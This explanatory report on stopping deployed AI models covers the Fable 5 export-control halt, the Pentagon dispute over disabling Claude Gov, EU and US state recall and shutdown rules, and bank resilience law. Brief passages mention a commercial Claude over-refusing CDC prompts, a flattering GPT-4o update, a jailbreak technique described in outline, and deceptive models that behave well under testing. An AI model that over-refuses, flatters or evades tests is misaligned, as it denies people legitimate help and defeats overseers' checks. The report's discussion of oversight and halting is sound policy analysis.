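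From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, again for up to half of the usage limit, but cut that limit by a third. A subscriber who could previously use 50 units a week on Fable 5 could now use about 33. Pro subscribers got a single $100 credit and then had to pay API prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

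Anthropic acknowledged that demand for the model had been hard to manage, so a shortage of computing power probably explains these limits better than the government order does. Many Pro subscribers still lost the model for a second time within six weeks, this time for commercial reasons. The company was evidently willing to withdraw a popular model from many paying customers when it was expensive to supply.

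### Where customers went

Four days after the halt, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it could give a big boost to models that anyone can download, including those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American companies' use of Chinese AI services rose sharply in June, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. But some of those models cost as little as a twentieth of the price of Claude Mythos, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its AI work to Chinese models because its bills were soaring. Customers had good reasons to switch even without a halt, so it is hard to say how many would have stayed if Fable 5 had remained available.

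Most of Anthropic's business did not depend on Fable 5. Willison reproduced July figures from Ramp, a payment card company that tracks AI spending by 70,000 businesses. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 8.3%, and Fable 5 came third. Willison thinks Fable 5's high price made it less popular. Some customers who moved to Opus 4.8 in June may also have decided it was good enough.

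The halt could have hurt Anthropic more by affecting its planned stock market listing than by reducing sales. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated Anthropic's prospects during the ban and again after the government lifted it. In the pessimistic case, Anthropic's estimated value 90 days after listing rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The middle estimate for the listing date moved from December to November. FutureSearch still expected Anthropic to name export controls as a risk in its listing documents, because the government had set a precedent.

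### The dispute over the order

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. The source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated case.

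Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. When asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of ...", according to S&P Global (2026). He added that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such assessments.

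Anthropic disagreed that one narrow jailbreak should lead to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release by the leading companies.

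More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

Anthropic's best evidence is that much weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. But the company ran that comparison itself, and its account changed slightly. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

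The comparison also does not show whether someone could extend the technique to abilities that only this model has. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks, though it expected people to find such jailbreaks eventually. The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had stronger evidence than Amazon's report.

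The way the dispute ended favours Anthropic. The government lifted the controls after the company had added a classifier aimed mainly at one technique and promised closer cooperation. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the whole world had to go without the model for nearly 19 days. The government might answer that it could not have known this on 12 June, but that would better justify a short pause than an open-ended one.

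The order's legal basis was also uncertain. It relied on rules about foreign military intelligence and on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

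Kessler told the hearing that a letter of this kind did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Rep. Liccardo had already told Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), that the order raised important questions for the wider AI industry.

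Both accounts are harder to accept without question because the two sides were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued.

Even so, the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to an order that arrived late on a Friday afternoon, took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the danger. A process with written evidence, a short pause and a deadline for review could have met most of its objections while letting the government act within hours.

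Since June, the government has put more effort into examining models before their release. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies that did not follow the voluntary process now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It made them widely available in July.

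## Deployments the developer cannot switch off

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide because every copy ran on Anthropic's machines or on those of distributors that acted on its request. Other models run on machines the developer cannot access. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, some license copies to customers that run them on their own machines, and some supply governments that keep their networks isolated from the internet. The developer can stop supplying such a model, but copies already in use keep running until their operators turn them off.

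| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the developer can do | How far a recall could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of people who downloaded published weights | Each operator, or the company that rents it the machines | Publish a warning and a corrected version | Willing users and cooperative hosting companies |
| A customer's own machines, under licence | The customer | Send a corrected version, end the licence, stop renewing a software key | Most customers, if their contracts require them to comply |
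| An isolated government network | The agency and its contractors | Warn the agency and offer a new model for it to test | As far as the agency agrees |
| A distributor's cloud | The distributor | Request removal, or demand it if the contract allows | All the distributor's customers, once it acts |

### Published weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude published models from their scheme of corrective measures because they consider restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable". A developer can delete the files from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, which makes new downloads harder. But people who already have the files can keep using, copying and retraining the model, and the developer has no full list of these people.

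A developer can do little through licence terms to stop people using a faulty model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for published models, is irrevocable, so a developer cannot withdraw permission after finding a fault. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to delete the model if Meta ends the licence because they broke its terms, but a fault in the model is not a breach by the user. Even if a licence allowed recalls, the developer would have to find each user who ignored a recall and take them to court.

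A recall can still prevent a lot of accidental harm. Suppose 90% of the organisations running a published model install a corrected version after a warning. If the fault is bad medical advice, the harm falls by roughly 90%. But if the danger is that the model helps people make weapons, anyone who wants that help will keep the old version, and the recall may achieve almost nothing.

Many people use published models through a hosting company and never download the weights. A developer could therefore stop much of the ordinary use of a faulty version within days by persuading the largest hosts to drop it, even without legal power over those hosts. But some customers choose published models because nobody can take them away, and they would probably keep their own copies.

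### Licensed copies and distributors

A developer that licenses a model to run on a customer's machines at least knows who the customer is. The contract can require the customer to stop using a version within a day of a warning, but the developer may have no way to check that the customer has stopped.

A software key that expires gives the developer more control. Suppose each copy needs a new key every 30 days and the renewal dates are evenly spread. If the developer stops issuing keys, half the copies stop within 15 days and all of them within 30. With daily keys, every copy would stop within 24 hours, but a customer that lost its connection for longer than that would also lose a model that was working properly. A skilled customer with full control of its machines might be able to remove the key check.

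A distributor is easier to deal with because one decision covers all its customers. But it has its own uptime commitments, and it may want to see evidence before it removes a model that many customers use. The developer can avoid an argument during an emergency by writing a removal deadline into the distribution contract.

### Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used special versions of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and its role in the deployment ends there. The department and outside cloud companies test each version before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov includes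 software that records how risky each prompt looks, but the software cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or their scores.

The dispute was about contract terms. In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

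The Defense Department warned in a court filing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt its red lines were being crossed, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off.

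Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Two of its executives said in sworn declarations that a deployed model is static and the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also cannot update Claude piece by piece like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it.

The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument. In a second declaration, a week after the first, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown in mid-operation and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the threat was a future version of the model that Anthropic had poisoned.

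The two courts that heard the dispute reached opposite results, but they disagreed more about the law than about the technology. In California, Judge Rita Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and added that the department decides when to install a new one. In Washington, the majority of the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not halt the Claude model that the military was using, but a military has to return to a developer whenever it wants a better model.

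### What the designation did and where the case stands

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose a ban that broad.

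The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March and was narrower. It barred the company from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Fortune (2026), the phase-out was meant to prevent disruption to critical operations, and the military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran.

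Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under the first statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no sound basis for expecting sabotage.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, a 2018 procurement law. The department can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

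Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed out that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

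If the ruling stands, it could discourage developers from keeping any power to halt a model they sell to the military. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, and wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A remote stop kept purely for safety would seem to fall under that reading. However, the secretary would still have to decide to use the law against the developer, and this case arose from a dispute over contract terms. A developer that agreed with the department in advance on its stop control might therefore have little to fear.

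Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law targeted subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The case for and against guaranteed continuity

A buyer has good reason to want a guarantee that its supplier cannot stop a model. An army that loses its intelligence software during an attack may lose lives within minutes, and a fire service or a power grid operator could face a similar risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), where he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that results when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Even a supplier that isn't hostile could stop a model because it misread the evidence,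 gave in to public pressure or, as with Fable 5, received a government order.

The department was worried about losing Claude, and its own remedy was to give it up altogether. A planned removal over six months lets staff test a replacement and choose a quiet moment to switch, which they can't do if a halt comes without warning.

The main objection to a guarantee is that it also protects a model with a serious fault. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before deployment will miss some dangers. A model may behave differently once it interacts with other systems, and a deceptive one might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Anthropic told the court that each version of Claude goes through extensive testing, and the government produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate. That was enough to answer a charge of sabotage, but it does not show that the tests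 would catch a rare, unintended fault.

The developer is likely to hear of such a fault first, because it has many other customers. It also knows how it trained the model and can produce a corrected one. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The incident supports both sides, because the developer's safeguards interfered with the agency's work and the agency needed the developer's help to resolve the problem.

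The developer usually knows more about how likely a fault is to be real, and the customer knows more about how much harm a halt would do. This division is extreme on an isolated network, because Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude is summarising a supply report or helping to choose a target. That seems a good reason to let the customer make the final decision about whether to halt, provided it has to listen to the developer first.

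### Sharing the power to stop

Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language for three months, looking for a compromise on how the department could use Claude, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote that they were "very close". But the department seems to have given little thought to milder steps before designating the company. The statute behind the first designation required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that he had. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into each use of Claude.

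The agency and the developer could both have some say over a halt. In the invented figures below, the agency recognises a real fault within a day 60% of the time, the developer does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who can order a halt | Chance of halting a real fault within a day | Chance of a needless halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The agency alone | 60% | 5% |
| The developer alone | 70% | 10% |
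| Either one | 88% | 14.5% |
| Only both together | 42% | 0.5% |

Requiring joint authorisation almost eliminates needless halts, but lets more than half of real faults continue past the first day. Letting either party halt the model catches the most faults, but gives the developer the veto that the department objected to.

It would be better for the agency to hold the only switch and for the developer to have a right to warn it. If the agency acted on every correct warning, it would also stop 88% of real faults within a day, and it could still reject false alarms. In practice, it would reject some correct warnings too. To keep warnings from being overlooked, the contract could require a named officer to answer each one within an hour and record the reasons for the decision.

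The Defense Department already controlled when to use Claude, but Anthropic received too little information to give good warnings. The department could have given the risk scores, or summaries of incidents, to Anthropic staff with security clearance. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance, so secrecy need not have ruled this out completely.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that lawmakers may need to require kill switches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). For an isolated network, such a rule would have to apply to the agency as well as the developer, since a switch at Anthropic's offices would not reach the model.

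Joint authorisation is even harder to accept when a customer needs it before using a model. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. The company may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for someone to answer the phone, so any exceptions would have to be agreed beforehand.

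Notice periods should depend on why the developer wants to withdraw the model. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it would probably want similar notice if a supplier left over a commercial or ethical disagreement. But six months is far too long to leave a dangerous fault in place. A contract could therefore require long notice of any withdrawal for business reasons and an immediate warning about a fault, with the agency deciding how quickly to act.

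Keeping an older model in reserve would make that decision easier. Because a new version of Claude replaces the old one completely, an agency could keep the previous version, already tested and approved, on spare machines inside its own network and switch back to it without contacting the developer. This works only if the older model lacks the fault. It would not help in a dispute like Anthropic's, because the same usage restrictions would apply to both versions. In that case, the agency would need an approved model from a second supplier.

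## Legal duties to stop a model and to keep services running

A contract can settle who may stop a model, but regulators can require a halt regardless of the contract, and can require customers to prepare for one. Safety laws cover withdrawing AI models and reporting the harm they do, while resilience laws, written mainly for banks, cover keeping services running when a supplier fails. Lawmakers drafted the two kinds of law largely without reference to each other.

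### Stop buttons and recalls under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's credit, sort job applications or form part of a medical device. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. A button that froze an agent after moving 6,000 of 10,000 customer records would probably not meet this standard.

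This rule gives the organisation that uses the system the ability to stop it. If a bank assesses loans with a tool built on Claude, the bank's staff must be able to stop the tool, but Claude keeps running for everyone else.

The company that supplies the system has a separate duty to act if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell its distributors, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes back or disables what customers already have. Halting a hosted model that customers already use is therefore closer to a recall. Danger alone does not trigger the duty, but the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, so a serious fault would usually be a breach.

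These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore go on for years using a credit-scoring tool that has no stop button. Replacing the model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change, so the supplier has a small reason to keep an old model.

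According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national regulator that finds a risky AI system in breach of the Act can also order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the supplier does too little, the regulator can ban or withdraw the system in its own country. The regulator must normally give the supplier at least 10 working days to respond before it issues an order, but it can skip this step in an emergency. Without that exception, the procedure would be far too slow for a model that was hurting people. Until the high-risk duties apply, regulators can use this procedure mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

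### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission itself to ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act uses the word "request", but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine for ignoring one of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with $104 million in the earlier example of halting one model for 19 days.

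The Commission may hold a formal dialogue with the developer before it makes a request, but it doesn't have to. Before it can impose a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the response. It can therefore request a withdrawal quickly, but punishing a refusal takes longer, and it cannot shut the model down directly.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of these measures. The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice". Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, began by requesting information from more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

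The July amendments gave the AI Office further powers over products like ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product. The Office can withdraw or recall most such products if they breach the Act. A company that ignores an order to correct a fault now faces EU penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, which is about $6.8 million a day for the same $50 billion company. A daily penalty is better suited to enforcing a halt than a single fine, because the company pays more the longer it keeps the model running.

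An EU recall would also be easier to carry out than the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. The EU's power covers a market, so a developer could comply by blocking users in EU countries. Developers can check a user's location much more easily than their nationality. Some people would get around the block with virtual private networks, as Italians did in 2023.

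### A voluntary promise to withdraw

According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, each company defines how much systemic risk it will accept, with a margin for error. If a model's risk exceeds that level, or seems likely to soon, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead.

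This is the closest rule now in operation to a general duty to halt a dangerous model. But the company sets the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it and decides what is necessary, with no deadline. Codes of this kind also have "limited legal effect", according to the amended Act, although the AI Office would probably question a company that broke its promise.

Like OpenAI's safety framework, the code requires a developer to record the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the code requires the developer to reassess the model in full and update its report, but not to pause the model in the meantime.

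The code protects independent testers from legal retaliation only if they do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without the developer's express permission. An outsider testing whether a halt works therefore needs the developer's consent to be protected.

### California's vetoed shutdown rule

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training and all copies and derivatives under the developer's control. It would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. The developer's safety plan would also have had to describe the conditions for ordering a shutdown.

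The same section of SB 1047 required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify what a developer should do if a dangerous model was also running part of a power grid. A developer could have read the clause as a reason to warn the operator first, to keep the model on for that operator, or just to record that it had considered the problem. Still, few other AI bills have recognised that a shutdown can itself cause harm.

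The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such a model. A cloud company could then have stopped a model even if its developer refused or could not be reached.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The laws that followed left out the shutdown capability, although he had not objected to it specifically.

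### What the later state laws kept

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They also protect employees who raise safety concerns, either directly or by building on existing protections. None of the three requires a developer to be able to halt a model or gives state officials a specific power to order a halt.

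The table compares these laws with the EU's rules and with SB 1047.

| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Ability to halt | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required, in the hands of the system's user | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Not expressly required, but the Commission can request a withdrawal | No fixed number of days |
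| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Implied by the promise to withdraw | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53, California | In force | Not required | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | 72 hours |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Required | 72 hours |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. SB 1047 used almost the same wording. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Illinois requires developers to alert the police or another public safety body within 24 hours. SB 53 has a similar rule.

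The EU code sets reporting deadlines according to the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadlines therefore do little to speed up detection, since a company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

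The laws also define incidents differently. Illinois counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, but it also counts deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The flattering GPT-4o update would almost certainly not have qualified under the Illinois definition, though it could have under the EU code if OpenAI had found that the model had seriously harmed someone's mental health.

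According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an Illinois incident report needs to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer need not say whether it stopped the model. The EU code, by contrast, requires developers to report what they have done or intend to do, with updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. These details are more useful to an official deciding whether to ask for a withdrawal.

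The published plans could still lead to halts. Illinois requires them to cover incident response, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. All three laws also require large developers to comply with their own plans, according to Wilson Sonsini. A promise to halt any model that met a certain condition would therefore be legally binding, which probably gives companies a reason to avoid making one. A developer whose plan promises only to "consider" a halt can comply by discussing one, without stopping the model.

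Illinois's annual independent audits, which start in 2028, may help more. Auditors will assess a developer's internal controls, so they could ask to see its shutdown procedure and the results of its last shutdown drill.

### What resilience law requires of a bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It covers technology they buy from outside suppliers, which almost certainly includes a hosted AI model. The strictest rules apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", such as payments or lending.

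DORA puts most of the duties on the bank. It must keep a register of its technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and record how hard each service would be to replace. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one supplier. It also needs a tested plan for leaving a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The plan must allow for the supplier's failure and for a decline in service quality, which would include a model that starts giving bad answers.

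Some of the rules apply to the supplier through its contract with the bank. For important functions, the contract must set precise performance targets and provide for a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere.

The UK has similar rules. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to plan separately for an orderly exit and for a "stressed" one, for example after a supplier collapses. Banks also set a limit on how long each important service can be down. Under a regime that took effect on 1 January 2025, the Treasury can designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption and prepare for an orderly end to its services. Regulators can direct it to do something or to stop, so in principle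 they could order it to keep a model running or to halt one.

EU supervisors also designate critical suppliers, which they then supervise directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through AWS, supervisors therefore directly oversee AWS but not Anthropic, which decides whether to withdraw the model.

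The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a risk in November 2024. The Bank of England's financial policy committee said in April 2025 that this risk is greatest when companies cannot switch suppliers quickly. US supervisors had already told banks in 2011 to make contingency plans for losing models they had bought from outside suppliers.

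### Testing a substitute

Suppose a bank uses one hosted model to assess personal loan applications and decides it could manage without the model for two days. Its exit plan names a second model from a different developer and a team of staff to handle difficult cases. To test the plan, the bank runs 10,000 old applications through the second model, whose recommendation differs from the first model's on 400. Staff review those cases and find that the second model was wrong in 300.

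The bank could still use the second model if it learned which applications caused the errors and sent those to staff. It would then need to practise switching models. If moving all the work took nine hours and the second developer had enough capacity on the day, the plan would meet the two-day limit. Checking only that the second model answered requests would have missed the 300 errors.

DORA requires banks to test their exit plans "sufficiently" but doesn't prescribe a test for the sudden loss of a model, so a bank might comply by just talking through its plan. Many exit plans assume an orderly departure over several months, but a safety halt may allow no time. A supervisor could address this by asking banks to show that they can keep operating if they lose their main model overnight.

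The AI Act may make it harder to switch models quickly. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, and from December 2027 a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance, can require a new assessment before anyone uses the changed system. A bank that replaced its model in an emergency might therefore keep its service running but create a legal problem. A change that the original assessment foresaw is not a substantial modification, so the supplier of a lending system should have its fallback assessed along with its main model.

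### Trading firms have to be able to stop

EU rules on algorithmic trading treat an emergency stop as part of keeping the business running. Since January 2018, an investment firm that trades by computer has needed a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market where it trades. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be able at any time to reach someone who does. The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

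The same regulation requires the firm's continuity plan to include a policy for using the kill function and a way to manage any remaining positions. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. A hospital or call centre that relied on an AI agent could write a similar plan, with the rules for stopping the agent alongside the procedure for working without it.

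The case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why stopping a system can be safer than rolling it back. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation caused Knight's system to send millions of unintended orders. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

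Some trading firms also have a kind of uptime commitment. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, generally has to do so for at least half of daily trading hours. EU rules excuse it when technical problems prevent it from managing its risks prudently. Many AI contracts lack a similar exception, and the 50% target leaves much more time for a stop than a 99.9% uptime commitment does.

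Trading is an easier case than AI services in other ways. The kill function cancels offers that nobody has yet accepted, and other firms usually remain in the market, whereas halting a model interrupts work that customers have already started. A trading firm also bears most of the loss if it leaves a faulty algorithm running, so it has more reason to stop than an AI developer whose contracts pass much of the loss from a faulty model to others. The trading rules are good evidence that regulators can make stopping routine, but weak evidence that an AI developer would stop as readily.

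### Whether resilience rules help or hinder a halt

Resilience rules may make a halt easier because customers have to prepare for losing a supplier. They may also make it harder, since banks would demand firm promises of continuity that developers would hesitate to break. Both effects are plausible because preparation mainly reduces customers' losses from a halt, while a promise of continuity adds to the developer's losses.

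In the earlier halting example, a halt costing $24 million was worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above 10%. Suppose banks bear a quarter of that cost, and their exit plans cut their losses by 60%. The total cost falls to $20.4 million and the threshold to 8.5%. The improvement is modest because other customers have no such plans. Requiring hospitals and utilities to have similar plans would lower the threshold further.

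The developer in that example considered only its own losses and waited until it was 40% sure. The banks' preparations would not change this, and could make the developer more reluctant to halt, since a bank with a tested second supplier may not come back. If compensation owed under its contracts with banks added $1.2 million to the cost of the halt, its threshold would rise from 40% to 50%. The same rules can therefore reduce society's losses from a halt while making the company responsible for ordering it less willing to do so.

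This conflict is avoidable under DORA. The regulation's transition requirement applies when a bank leaves a supplier, so a temporary halt need not breach it. A permanent withdrawal is harder, because the developer could have to keep providing the bank with a model it considers dangerous. The contract can avoid this by defining the service as access to a suitable model from the developer, who could then supply an older one during the transition.

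DORA also lets supervisors, as a last resort, require financial companies to suspend their use of a designated supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks the supervisors identified. So although DORA is meant to keep services running, it provides for cases where continuing to use a service is more dangerous than stopping. This power doesn't cover a developer that hasn't been designated.

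The two sets of rules are least coordinated on incident reporting. A bank that suffers a major technology incident must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A financial supervisor could therefore learn that a bank has lost access to its model long before a safety regulator learns why the developer withdrew it. Regulators could fix much of this by agreeing to share reports, without creating new duties for anyone.

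### Proposals for new powers

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has suggested that lawmakers may need to require kill switches, which would revive the main idea of SB 1047. Anthropic has also called for the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law. A kill-switch rule ensures that someone can stop a model but does not settle who decides to stop it. A power to block deployments gives that decision to officials, but if they can use it only before launch, it does not help with faults that appear later.

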